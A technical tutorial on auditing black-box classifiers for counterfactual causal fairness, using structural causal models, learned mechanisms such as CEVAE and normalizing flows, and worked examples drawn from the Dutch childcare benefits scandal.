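# Auditing a Black-Box Classifier for Causal Fairness with an Estimated Causal Mechanism

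## What the audit measures and what the auditor lacks

Causal fairness auditing tests whether an automated decision about a person would have been different if the person's race, sex, nationality or other sensitive attribute had been different. The audit examines a classifier, a model that sorts people into classes such as "likely fraud" and "unlikely fraud" or gives each person a score. The classifier is often a black box, which means the auditor can observe its outputs, and can usually feed it chosen profiles, but cannot inspect its workings. Older fairness tests compare outcomes between groups, while a causal audit compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. To construct that version, the auditor needs an account of how the sensitive attribute affects everything else in the person's file.

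Such an audit would have been useful in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced an algorithmic system to find incorrect and potentially fraudulent benefit applications. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that one of the system's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authorities had been up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

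Suppose an outside auditor can now query a fraud model of this kind and wants to know whether nationality changes its scores. The difference in selection rates is a reason to investigate, but the auditor cannot tell from it how much of the difference comes from nationality, because the two groups of parents may also differ in income and in many other ways.

### Why removing the attribute does not settle the matter

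Deleting nationality from the model's inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", is a weak remedy because other inputs carry its effects. The glossary of Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives postal code as an example of a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with nationality or ethnicity. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often makes it easy to predict a person's race with fairly high accuracy. In September 2026, the Danish Data Ethics Council warned in *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* that an algorithm with no information on ethnicity, sex or age can still produce systematically different results for different groups.

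Deletion can even create unfairness where there was none. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, show this with a car insurer who wants to predict accident rates, Y. Aggressive driving, U, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also makes drivers prefer red cars, X. People of a certain race, A, are more likely to drive red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. In linear form, X = αA + βU and Y = γU. If the insurer regresses accidents on car colour alone, the prediction is λX, with

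λ = βγ Var(U) / (α² Var(A) + β² Var(U)).

This is not zero, so the same driver would have been charged a different premium if their race had been different, because they would have chosen a different car. If the insurer adds race back to the model, least squares gives X the weight γ/β and A the weight −αγ/β. Substituting αA + βU for X leaves γU, so the prediction no longer depends on race, and the model that uses race is the fair one.

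The trick works only for that causal structure. Kusner and colleagues also consider a city that predicts arrests from neighbourhood. Segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, as before, but neighbourhood now affects arrests directly, because police patrol some areas more heavily. Regressing on both race and neighbourhood no longer gives a fair prediction. The auditor therefore cannot judge whether a model is fair from a list of its inputs alone, and has to know which variables affect which.

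### Causal graphs, structural causal models and Bob

A causal graph records that knowledge as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. In the insurance example, an arrow runs from race to car colour, and arrows run from aggressive driving to both car colour and accidents.

A structural causal model (SCM) adds the equations. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a long treatment that connects these tools to anti-discrimination law, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining an SCM by four components: the observed variables V, the unobserved background terms U, a probability distribution over U, and one function for each observed variable,

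vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes, its "parents" in the graph. The background terms cover whatever else makes one person differ from another. Once they have values, the equations determine everything on the person's file. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations as they are.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a small example based on the Dutch scandal. A tax authority has a model that predicts the probability that someone has committed fraud. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and income I lies between 0 and 1. The assumed graph has a single arrow, N → I, and the income equation is

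I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U.

Bob is local, has an income of 0.9, and receives a fraud score of 0.2. The auditor takes three steps to find out what his file would have looked like if he had been an immigrant.

1. Abduction: infer Bob's background term from his actual profile. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U, his U is 0.2.
2. Action: set N to 0, whatever ordinarily determines nationality.
3. Prediction: recompute the rest of the profile with the same U. Income becomes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

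The result, an immigrant with an income of 0.7, is Bob's counterfactual input. The auditor sends it to the classifier and compares the output with 0.2.

A real immigrant who also has an income of 0.9 is the wrong comparison for Bob. By the income equation, that person has a U of 0.4, twice Bob's, so the two differ in more than nationality. Kusner and colleagues point out that two people with the same recorded profile but different values of A usually have different background terms, so comparing them can show a difference even when the predictor is fair to both.

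Abduction gives a single number for Bob because the equation adds U, which we can recover by subtraction. In other models, many values of U fit the same profile, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them and prediction gives a distribution of counterfactual inputs. Kusner and colleagues define their criterion in this probabilistic form, but Valério and colleagues use single values to isolate the uncertainty from the choice of graph.

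An older dispute concerns whether race or sex can be a cause at all, since nobody can set them by experiment. Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions, which may be possible separately even if not together. For instance, experimenters who randomise the names on job applications intervene on the perception of race. This defence seems reasonable, but the auditor must then specify which aspects of race or nationality the graph's arrows stand for.

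### Counterfactual fairness and the audit score

With these tools Kusner and colleagues define a predictor Ŷ as counterfactually fair if, for every profile x, every actual value a and every alternative value a′ of the sensitive attribute,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a) for all y.

Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received had A been a′, with the background terms kept as inferred by abduction. The fairness condition requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution in the actual and counterfactual cases.

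A classifier can violate counterfactual fairness even if nationality is not one of its inputs. Suppose the fraud score is 0.65 − 0.5I, where I is income. Bob's actual profile gives 0.20 and his counterfactual input gives 0.30, so the model violates counterfactual fairness. An auditor who only flipped the nationality field on Bob's file, and left his income at 0.9, would have found no difference.

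The definition applies person by person, and for a reason. Kusner and colleagues consider the weaker demand that the average prediction stay the same if everyone's A were set to one value or the other. A model could meet that demand while strongly favouring half the population and strongly disfavouring the other half. Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, is also a statement about averages:

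P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′).

It needs no causal model, which makes it easy to check but also means that it cannot trace a gap to its source.

Real classifiers rarely give everyone exactly the same output for actual and counterfactual inputs, so an audit reports an audit score, a number that summarises how far the outputs differ. This may be the average change in the classifier's score or, for yes-or-no decisions, a natural choice is the switch rate, the share of people whose decision changes. Valério and colleagues split the switch rate by direction. Their positive switch rate is the share of people with an originally negative prediction whose counterfactual prediction is positive, and their negative switch rate is the share of people with an originally positive prediction whose counterfactual prediction is negative. In a fraud model, "positive" means flagged, so a high positive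 switch rate is unfavourable to the counterfactual group.

Switch rates depend on the cut-off as well as on the scores. Bob's score moves by 0.10 whatever the cut-off, but he counts as a switch if the authority flags everyone above 0.25 and does not if it flags everyone above 0.5.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Counterfactual fairness does not distinguish between the routes by which A influences a decision. Courts and regulators often want to know which route was involved, so the auditor sorts the other variables into two sets. A affects the mediators, W, which in turn affect the decision. The confounders, Z, affect both A and the decision. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), for example, A is a defendant's race, the outcome is a predicted recidivism score, prior criminal record is a mediator and birthplace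 is a confounder.

Ŷ(a₁, W(a₀)) is the prediction a person would receive if A were a₁ but the mediators had the values they would take under a₀. Rho and colleagues define three effects of changing A from a₀ to a₁. The first two apply to people whose actual value of A is a.

The direct effect is P(Ŷ(a₁, W(a₀)) = y | a) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = y | a), the change in the probability of predicting y when A changes from a₀ to a₁ and the mediators W keep their values under a₀.

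The indirect effect is P(Ŷ(a₀, W(a₁)) = y | a) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = y | a). A stays at a₀, and only the mediators W change, to the values they would have had under a₁.

The spurious effect is P(Ŷ(a₀) = y | a₁) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = y | a₀). It is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had the same value of A, because the groups differ in the confounders.

An auditor with query access can submit a profile that treats someone as local for one purpose and as an immigrant for another, even though no real person fits it. If the invented fraud score becomes 0.70 − 0.05N − 0.5I, Bob still scores 0.20. The profile with N = 0 and income 0.9 scores 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.05. The profile with N = 1 and income 0.7 scores 0.30, so the indirect effect is 0.10. Changing both gives 0.35, a total effect of 0.15. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because this score is linear,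 but they may not in a model where nationality and income interact. The spurious effect is zero here because the graph contains no common cause.

For the gap between groups there is an exact accounting. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that

P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀) = DE(a₀→a₁) − IE(a₁→a₀) − SE(a₁→a₀),

with the direct and indirect effects taken among people whose actual value is a₀. The minus signs are there because those two terms measure the change in the opposite direction.

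The components can cancel each other out. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. The sensitive attribute is whether a teacher's class started the year at a low or a high level. In rich neighbourhoods, the system fires 25% of teachers with low-level classes and 6.75% of those with high-level classes. In poor neighbourhoods, it fires 1% and 2% respectively. Rich and poor neighbourhoods have equal numbers of schools, but 80% of classes start at a high level in rich neighbourhoods and only 20% do in poor ones. Overall, the system fires 5.8% of the teachers in each group. But it would fire 13% of teachers if every class started at a low level, and 4.4% if every class started at a high level.

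The decomposition explains why the two groups' firing rates match. Had the teachers with high-level classes been given low-level ones, the system would have fired 20.2% of them instead of 5.8%, a direct effect of 14.4 percentage points. The spurious component is equally large in the opposite direction, because teachers with low-level classes work mostly in poor areas, where the system fires hardly anyone. The two components cancel, so the system would pass a test of demographic parity.

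### Choosing the paths that count

Some routes from A to the decision may be acceptable. Loftus and colleagues recount that in autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study. Departments made the decisions, and each admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, but more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) regard an effect of sex through choice of department as not unfair. They propose that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only.

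Kusner and colleagues give a formal version, in which the variables on no unfair path, here called F, stay at their observed values f:

P(Ŷ(a, f) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, f) = y | X = x, A = a) for all y.

In words, the prediction stays the same when A changes and only the variables on unfair paths respond.

The corresponding quantity is the path-specific effect. For a set of paths π, Makhlouf and colleagues write it as

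PSE(π) = P(Ŷ(a₁ along π, a₀ elsewhere) = y) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = y),

the change in the prediction when the new value of A travels along the chosen paths and the old value along all the others. In a linear model this reduces to multiplying coefficients. Chiappa and Gillam work through a case where A affects the decision Y directly, through a variable M, and through a further variable L that depends on both A and M. They count the arrows A → Y and A → M as unfair and A → L as fair. With θ for the coefficient on each arrow, and A changing from 0 to 1,

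PSE = θ(A→Y) + θ(A→M) · [θ(M→Y) + θ(M→L) · θ(L→Y)].

L matters only in so far as it passes on what A did to M.

The auditor has to choose which arrows belong in π, because no calculation can settle it. The statisticians who first analysed the Berkeley figures concluded that socialisation and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues use this conclusion to argue that one can still judge the outcome unfair, because of causes upstream of the admissions office. The choice of arrows can reverse a verdict. If the auditor accepts income as a legitimate ground for suspicion, the query for Bob keeps his income at 0.9, and the fraud score of 0.65 − 0.5I passes. If not, the query sets his income to 0.7, and the same model fails by 0.10.

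### Two mechanisms, one of them unknown

The calculations for Bob took the income equation as given, but an auditor in the field doesn't have it. A social process determines Bob's income from his nationality and background term, and the classifier then computes a fraud score from his file. The auditor can evaluate the classifier exactly by querying it, but has to use data and background knowledge to estimate the process that generates its inputs, with tools that range from linear regression to learned generative models. The result, called the estimated mechanism, is a model of how people come to have the files they have, not of the classifier.

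Suppose the auditor estimates the effect of nationality on income as 0.1 when it is really 0.2, and gets everything else right. Abduction then gives Bob a U of 0.3, and his counterfactual income comes out at 0.8. For that income, the classifier 0.65 − 0.5I returns 0.25. The measured change is 0.05, half the true change. The classifier's answers were all correct, and further queries would not reveal the auditor's mistake.

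How exactly the auditor knows the classifier depends on the kind of access.

With free queries, the auditor can submit any profile, including ones that belong to no actual person. Most of the calculations above assume this access, and outsiders sometimes obtain it. After public records requests and months of negotiation, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports received the machine learning model behind Rotterdam's welfare-fraud risk scores and designed an experiment on it.

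An auditor who has only logged inputs and outputs can see what the classifier returned for real people but cannot test new profiles. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes this level of access as typical of ranking systems in hiring and credit scoring, where the auditor has the input features, the protected attributes and the resulting ranking but not the scoring function. Unless the log contains someone with Bob's counterfactual profile, the auditor must fit a substitute for the classifier, and the audit depends on two estimates, the causal mechanism and the substitute classifier.

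Rho and colleagues consider it usual for the auditor to see only the classifier's outputs, not its inputs. In that case, the auditor can match the scores to other records about the same people and treat the score as another variable in the causal graph, with its own unknown equation.

In all three cases the estimated mechanism can be wrong, and in more than one way:

- The graph may have a missing, superfluous or reversed arrow, which is easy to get wrong when, as Valério and colleagues point out, ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs.
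- The functional form may be wrong, for instance if the auditor fits a straight line where nationality lowers high incomes more than low ones.
- Hidden confounding may distort the estimate, as it would if parents' wealth, absent from the data, influenced both where Bob's family lived and what he earns.
- Finite data leave sampling error in every fitted coefficient, and the error grows as the auditor divides people into smaller groups.

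More data will reduce the sampling error but will not supply a variable that nobody recorded. Many sets of equations fit even a perfect record of the observed variables, and they can imply different counterfactuals for the same person.

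## How the audit is run with a learned causal model

Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, proposed a way to run such an audit when nobody can write down Bob's income equation. They mainly aimed to build fair prediction models, but the first two stages of their method produce an estimated mechanism that an auditor can also use on somebody else's classifier. The auditor draws a causal graph and fits a neural network based on it to people's records. The network then generates two versions of each person's file, one with the actual sensitive attribute and one with it switched. The auditor sends both versions to the black box and compares the outputs, which should be about the same if the classifier meets the fairness requirement.

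For this, the auditor needs records that contain the classifier's inputs and the sensitive attribute, but not the classifier's training data. Helwegen and Braaksma (2020) point out in *Fair algorithms in context*, a companion paper for general readers, that this requirement can conflict with privacy, since preventing ethnic discrimination is likely to require data on ethnicity.

### Drawing the graph

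The graph comes mainly from domain knowledge, and Helwegen and colleagues recommend consulting people with different perspectives when drawing it. At this stage they use the data only to check the independences that the graph implies. In the simplest of their three templates, the sensitive attribute A and a set of hidden variables Z both affect the covariates X (the ordinary entries on a person's file), and A, Z and X all affect the outcome Y. Z represents unrecorded factors, such as parents' wealth, that influence several entries at once. Drawing an arrow from A to every covariate is cautious, because an unnecessary arrow reduces statistical efficiency to some extent, whereas a missing one biases the estimates.

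The next template adds base variables, B, which affect other variables but are independent of A. The fullest template also adds resolving variables, R, which depend on A, but the auditor may regard A's influence through them as fair. R sits between X and Y, so the graph has arrows from A to X, R and Y, from X to R and Y, and from R to Y. B and Z each have arrows to X, R and Y.

Helwegen and colleagues, in their work on Dutch welfare records, treated the recent change in a person's purchasing power as a base variable, income and education as covariates, and past involvement in crime as a resolving variable. They had planned to make age a base variable too, but moved it to the covariates because it was not independent of ethnicity. They could test for independence using the data, but not whether a criminal record should count as resolving. An auditor who believes that the police stop some ethnic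 groups more often than others would have reason to object to treating it that way.

None of the templates has an arrow into A, the sensitive attribute. Helwegen and colleagues count any sensitive cause of A as part of A, such as a mother's ethnicity when A is her child's ethnicity. A cause of A that is not sensitive would require a different graph.

### Fitting the autoencoder

To estimate the mechanism, the auditor fits a causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE), which Louizos et al. introduced in 2017. An autoencoder has two neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into hidden numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the record from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a probability distribution over the hidden numbers instead of a single value for each.

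The encoder does the work of abduction. For a person with attribute a, base variables b, covariates x and resolving variables r, it returns

q(z | a, b, x, r),

which consists of a mean and a variance for each component of Z. The outcome Y is not among the inputs, so the auditor can also process people whose outcome nobody knows yet.

The decoder replaces the structural equations. It is a chain of smaller networks in the order of the graph:

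p(x | a, b, z), then p(r | a, b, x, z), then p(y | a, b, x, r, z).

Each network receives only the direct causes of the variables it predicts. It returns a normal distribution for a continuous variable such as income and a probability for a yes-or-no variable such as past involvement in drug crime.

Each of these networks splits near its output into separate heads, one for each value of A. Locals' records go through one head and immigrants' through the other, but both groups share the earlier layers. To switch someone's nationality, the auditor feeds the same z to the other head. This allows the effect of nationality on income to vary from person to person, whereas in Bob's equation it is always 0.2. However, each head learns from only one group, so if few immigrants in the data have a Z like Bob's, the immigrant head has little data for estimating his counterfactual income.

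Training adjusts both networks to maximise the sum of two terms, added up over everyone in the data:

L_reg = E_q[log p(z) − log q(z | a, b, x, r)]

L_rec = E_q[log p(x | a, b, z) + log p(r | a, b, x, z) + log p(y | a, b, x, r, z)]

E_q stands for the average over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The reconstruction term, L_rec, is high when the decoder gives a high probability to the person's actual record. The regularisation term, L_reg, compares the encoder's distribution with p(z), a simple distribution that the auditor fixes in advance. It is zero when the two are the same and negative otherwise. Suppose p(z) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder gives Bob a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. His regularisation term is then

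−½(1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) ≈ −0.82.

The sum of the two terms is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data. The log-likelihood is usually too hard to compute, so the auditor maximises the bound instead.

The terms conflict. With too little regularisation, the encoder can store most of a file in Z, including traces of the person's nationality. Those traces would remain after switching A, so the switch would change too little. With too much regularisation, the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, and abduction provides no information about Bob in particular. Helwegen and colleagues report that the regularisation term went to zero in their simulation. Taken literally, this would mean that Z no longer distinguished one person from another. Their reconstructions came close to the original distributions, but a model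 can match the distributions for a population without capturing anything about the individuals in it.

Z also has to be independent of A. Helwegen and colleagues checked this by plotting Z in two dimensions for each ethnic group and watching the groups become harder to tell apart during training. Chiappa and Gillam force independence by adding a penalty to the objective, but Helwegen and colleagues left the penalty out to interfere as little as possible with the causal effect estimates. Visual inspection is a fairly weak test, and a stricter one would be to train another classifier to predict A from Z and see whether it does better than chance.

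The method depends on three assumptions:

- The causal graph is correct.
- Z represents all the unobserved confounders sufficiently well.
- The effects along the unfair paths are identifiable.

Helwegen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is hard to verify and that a CEVAE has limited guarantees of recovering the true effects. They still expected Z to work well for the welfare data, which combined municipal, police, tax and debt records. This is plausible because a hidden cause should be easier to infer when it affects many records than when it affects two or three.

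### Generating two versions of each file

Once the model is trained, the auditor runs the encoder on each person's actual file to infer Z. The decoder then runs twice with the same Z, once with the actual A and once with the other value. *Generating Counterfactuals for Causal Fairness*, an online article about a similar autoencoder, gives a formula for the switched version:

P(X(a′) | file) = ∫ p(X | A = a′, Z) q(Z | file) dZ.

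In words, it averages the decoder's output over all the values of Z that the encoder considers plausible for that person.

Helwegen and colleagues compare the two generated versions with each other, rather than the switched version with the real file, to guard against reconstruction error. Suppose the decoder gives Bob an income of 0.86 as a local and 0.66 as an immigrant, although his real income is 0.90. The classifier 0.65 − 0.5I returns 0.22 and 0.32, a difference of 0.10. Bob's real file scores 0.20, so comparing the switched version with it would give a difference of 0.12, of which 0.02 comes from the decoder's imprecision.

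The reconstruction is imprecise partly because Z contains less than the U in Bob's equation, which covered everything about his income that nationality did not explain. Z covers mainly what several entries on a file have in common, and the decoder treats the rest as random noise. If the auditor draws that noise separately for each version of a file, the two versions will differ even where nationality has no effect. Using the decoder's average output avoids this but makes the files less realistic. Someone with a 70% chance of having a partner in debt would get a 0.7 in a field where every real file has a 0 or a 1.

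The auditor should therefore check that the black box behaves similarly on real and generated files. Helwegen and colleagues compared its accuracy on the two. In the welfare data, accuracy fell from 0.67 on real files to 0.57 on generated files for one model and 0.54 for another. Because the drop was so large, they declined to interpret the fairness scores.

### Switching only the unfair paths

If the auditor switches A throughout the decoder, the second file also includes any effects of A that count as fair. To exclude them, the auditor supplies the actual A to some parts of the decoder and the switched A to others. The result is a nested counterfactual, a counterfactual value computed from other counterfactual values.

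Helwegen and colleagues give the example of a graph in which A → R → Y is the only fair path from A to Y. The second dataset then contains the switched covariates, X(a′), but its resolving variables are

R* = R(X(a′), Z, B, A).

These are the values R would take if the covariates X responded to the switched value of A (the path A → X → R) while R still received the person's actual A directly (the path A → R).

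To see this in numbers, suppose Bob's file also has an entry for debt, D, which the auditor treats as a resolving variable. Let the equations be

I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I

D = 0.8 − 0.5I − 0.2N + U_D.

Bob has N = 1, an income of 0.9 and a U_D of 0.05, so his debt is 0.20. If everything responds to the switch, his income falls to 0.7 and his debt rises to 0.50. In the nested version his income also falls to 0.7, but the debt equation still has N = 1, so his debt rises only to 0.30.

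Suppose the black box computes a fraud score of 0.5 − 0.4I + 0.3D. Bob's actual file scores 0.20, the fully switched file 0.37 and the nested one 0.31. The total effect of nationality is therefore 0.17, but only 0.11 of it comes through unfair paths, so an auditor who switched everything would overstate the unfairness by 0.06. This black box has no input for nationality. If it had one, that input would carry the direct path, A → Y, and the auditor would switch it as well.

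The standard method does not apply if one of the paths A → X → Y and A → X → R → Y is fair and the other is unfair, because only their combined effect is identifiable.

Helwegen and Braaksma note that developers have an interest in allowing as much information as possible, because excluding information can make their models less accurate. They suggest that a democratically chosen person, such as a city councillor, could decide what information is off limits.

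### Other ways to learn the mechanism

A CEVAE infers hidden variables that affect many entries in the file. Most alternatives give each variable its own background term, which simplifies abduction but assumes no hidden confounding.

The simplest alternative is a set of linear equations. Valério and colleagues fit one to each causal graph they consider plausible, so that each variable is

xⱼ = cⱼ + Σₖ βₖⱼxₖ + uⱼ,

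where the sum runs over the variable's parents. Abduction is subtraction, as it was for Bob, and the background term drops out of the difference between the counterfactual and the actual value:

xⱼ′ − xⱼ = Σₖ βₖⱼ(xₖ′ − xₖ).

Because the equations are linear, switching A from 0 to 1 changes everyone's income by the same amount, whatever else is on their file, so the model can't represent effects that differ between people. Linear equations are easy to inspect and quick to fit, which matters because one of the experiments by Valério and colleagues involved more than a thousand graphs. But they are awkward for categories such as occupation. Valério and colleagues turn these into separate 0-or-1 variables, and a linear equation can return values in between. The method assumes there are no hidden variables.

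*VACA* (variational causal graph autoencoder; Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2021) keeps the autoencoder but builds the causal graph into both the encoder and the decoder. Each variable has its own node and hidden term, and in each layer a node combines its state with those of its parents. The encoder has no hidden layers, so a variable's hidden term depends only on that variable and its parents.

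The decoder needs more depth to keep direct and indirect effects separate. If the longest directed path in the graph has γ arrows, the decoder needs at least γ − 1 hidden layers. In Bob's file with debts, the path N → I → D has two arrows, so one hidden layer is enough. In that layer, the influence that reaches debt through income passes through the income node. To set income to a fixed value, an auditor can cut that route by removing the arrow from nationality to income, which leaves the direct route from nationality to debt intact.

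To compute a counterfactual, the auditor runs the encoder twice. The first run uses Bob's actual file and produces hidden terms for nationality, income and debt. The second run uses a copy of the file with nationality switched, and the auditor keeps only the new nationality term. The decoder then combines that term with the original terms for income and debt.

VACA assumes that the auditor knows the true graph and that there are no hidden confounders. If the auditor suspects that a hidden confounder affects a group of variables, Sanchez-Martin and colleagues recommend merging the group into a single node with one shared hidden term. After merging, the auditor cannot distinguish the paths between those variables.

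Both kinds of autoencoder only approximate abduction. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, avoid the approximation by using a network that runs in both directions. It converts a file x into background terms, u = T(x), and converts them back, x = T⁻¹(u). Each background term depends on its own variable and that variable's parents, and it always changes in one direction as its own variable increases. Two people of the same nationality with different incomes therefore cannot have the same background term for income. The network has an exact formula for the log-likelihood, so training does not have to settle for a lower bound:

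log p(x) = log p(T(x)) + log |det ∇T(x)|.

The first part on the right is the log-probability of the background terms. The second corrects for how much T stretches or compresses the data around x.

To switch the sensitive attribute, the auditor computes u from the actual file, overwrites A, recomputes only A's own background term and runs the network backwards. Suppose the flow has learned that u = (I − m)/s for income, where m is the group's average and s is its spread. For locals, m = 0.7 and s = 0.2, and for immigrants, m = 0.5 and s = 0.1. Bob, a local with an income of 0.9, has a background term of (0.9 − 0.7)/0.2 = 1. As an immigrant he would have an income of 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, instead of the 0.7 the linear equation gave. The results differ because the linear equation preserves his distance from the group average, whereas the flow preserves that distance divided by the group's spread.

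The abduction is exact for the fitted network, but the network may still differ from the process that determined Bob's income. Javaloy and colleagues assume that the true equations are invertible and differentiable, that the graph has no loops and that the background terms are independent of one another. The last assumption rules out hidden confounding, and training does not test it. The continuous background term of a yes-or-no variable cannot be recovered from a single 0 or 1, so the researchers add random noise between 0 and 1 to each discrete value. The same file can therefore yield different background terms depending on the noise.

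Researchers disagree about how many layers a flow should have. Javaloy and colleagues recommend one, arguing that one layer can approximate any function of the required type and respects the causal graph by design. Zhou, Lu and Xu (2024), in *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow*, object that nobody has proved this for any concrete network. They trained a one-layer flow on simulated data and found that one of its background terms was far from the normal distribution it should have had.

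Simply adding layers, however, can make the model violate the causal graph. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an admissions system where gender affects the decision only through an applicant's score. With a middle layer, gender can affect the decision by another route, so two applicants with the same score can get different results. They instead divide the variables into batches, with causes before effects, and transform one batch at a time, using as many layers as necessary. They too assume that the background terms are independent.

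The choice of method therefore depends on whether the auditor is more concerned about hidden factors or imprecise abduction. If an unrecorded factor such as parents' wealth probably affects several entries on the file, a CEVAE is designed to account for it, though its abduction is less precise. If the file is nearly complete, a flow seems preferable. In their standard forms, none of these methods can handle a hidden variable that affects both A and the rest of the file.

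### Scoring the difference

Whichever mechanism the auditor has used, the black box has now returned two outputs per person. Let s(xᵢ) be its score for person i with the actual attribute and s(xᵢ′) its score with the attribute switched. The mean absolute change for n people is

(1/n) Σᵢ |s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)|.

Here are invented fraud scores for Bob and five other people. The tax authority flags everyone who scores above 0.50.

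| Person | Actual nationality | Score, actual | Score, switched | Flagged, actual | Flagged, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Local | 0.20 | 0.30 | No | No |
| Anna | Local | 0.45 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Carla | Local | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Deniz | Immigrant | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Emeka | Immigrant | 0.70 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| Farah | Immigrant | 0.35 | 0.30 | No | No |

The absolute changes are 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, so the mean absolute change is 0.10. The decision changes for Anna, Carla and Deniz, which gives a switch rate of 3/6, or 50%.

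In symbols, the positive and negative switch rates of Valério and colleagues are

PSR = Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ = 0, ŷᵢ′ = 1} / Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ = 0}

NSR = Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ = 1, ŷᵢ′ = 0} / Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ = 1},

where ŷᵢ and ŷᵢ′ are the actual and counterfactual decisions, 1 means flagged, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Three of the six people were not flagged originally, and one of them, Anna, switches, so the PSR is 1/3. Of the three who were flagged, Carla and Deniz switch, so the NSR is 2/3.

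These pooled rates are hard to interpret because they mix two interventions. Anna would be flagged if she were an immigrant, and Deniz would not be flagged if he were a local. Both cases point to a bias against immigrants, but one raises the PSR and the other raises the NSR. Valério and colleagues therefore report the rates separately for each direction of the switch. When locals become immigrants, the PSR is 1/2 and the NSR is 1/1. When immigrants become locals, the PSR is 0/1 and the NSR is 1/2. With so few people, a single decision can move a rate from 0% to 100%. A real audit can have the same problem if the classifier flags hardly anyone in one group.

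Sanchez-Martin and colleagues use a measure that allows for uncertainty about each person's counterfactual file. For a classifier h and a person with file x, it is

uf(x) = |P(h = y | A set to a, x) − P(h = y | A set to a′, x)|.

If the mechanism returns a single file for each value of A, unfairness is 1 for Anna, Carla and Deniz and 0 for the others, and its average equals the switch rate. An autoencoder can instead return many possible files. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of the files Anna could have had as a local and 70% of those she could have had as an immigrant. Her unfairness is then 0.6, which the auditor can calculate without assuming which file she would have had.

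Javaloy and colleagues average the difference without taking its absolute value:

E[P(h = 1 | A set to 1, x) − P(h = 1 | A set to 0, x)].

With locals coded as 1, Anna and Deniz each contribute −1 and Carla contributes +1, so the result is −1/6. The minus sign means that the classifier flags people more often when their status is set to immigrant than when it is set to local. But Anna's and Carla's contributions cancel out, which is the weakness of averages that Kusner and colleagues pointed out. An auditor would do well to report this figure together with one that uses absolute values.

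Helwegen and colleagues give each classifier a "CF score", which they describe as a comparison between the predictions for the two reconstructed datasets, but they print no formula for it. A lower score means a fairer classifier. When they held the contribution of A constant in a logistic regression, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.45. They do not specify whether these numbers are average changes in probability, shares of switched decisions or something else, so a reader can use them to rank the classifiers in that experiment but cannot compare them with switch rates from other audits.

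## Theory: when data cannot determine the counterfactuals

The auditor cannot check counterfactual inputs against reality, because nobody ever observes Bob as an immigrant. The auditor can only check whether the fitted model reproduces the files of real locals and real immigrants. A model can pass that test perfectly and still get almost every counterfactual wrong, even with unlimited data, the correct causal graph and no hidden confounding.

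### Two mechanisms behind the same data

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give a short example. The sensitive attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the background term U is uniform between 0 and 1. Let Y be an entry on a person's file, such as a test result. In group 1, Y = U. In group 0, there are two candidate mechanisms:

Shift: Y = U − 1

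Flip: Y = −U.

Both mechanisms spread the results in group 0 evenly between −1 and 0. They therefore produce identical data, and no amount of it could show which one is correct.

However, they disagree about individuals. For someone in group 0 with a result of −0.9, U is 0.1 under the shift, so the result in group 1 would have been 0.1, close to the bottom. Under the flip, U is 0.9 and the result would have been 0.9, close to the top. In general, for a result y in group 0, the counterfactual result is 1 + y under the shift and −y under the flip.

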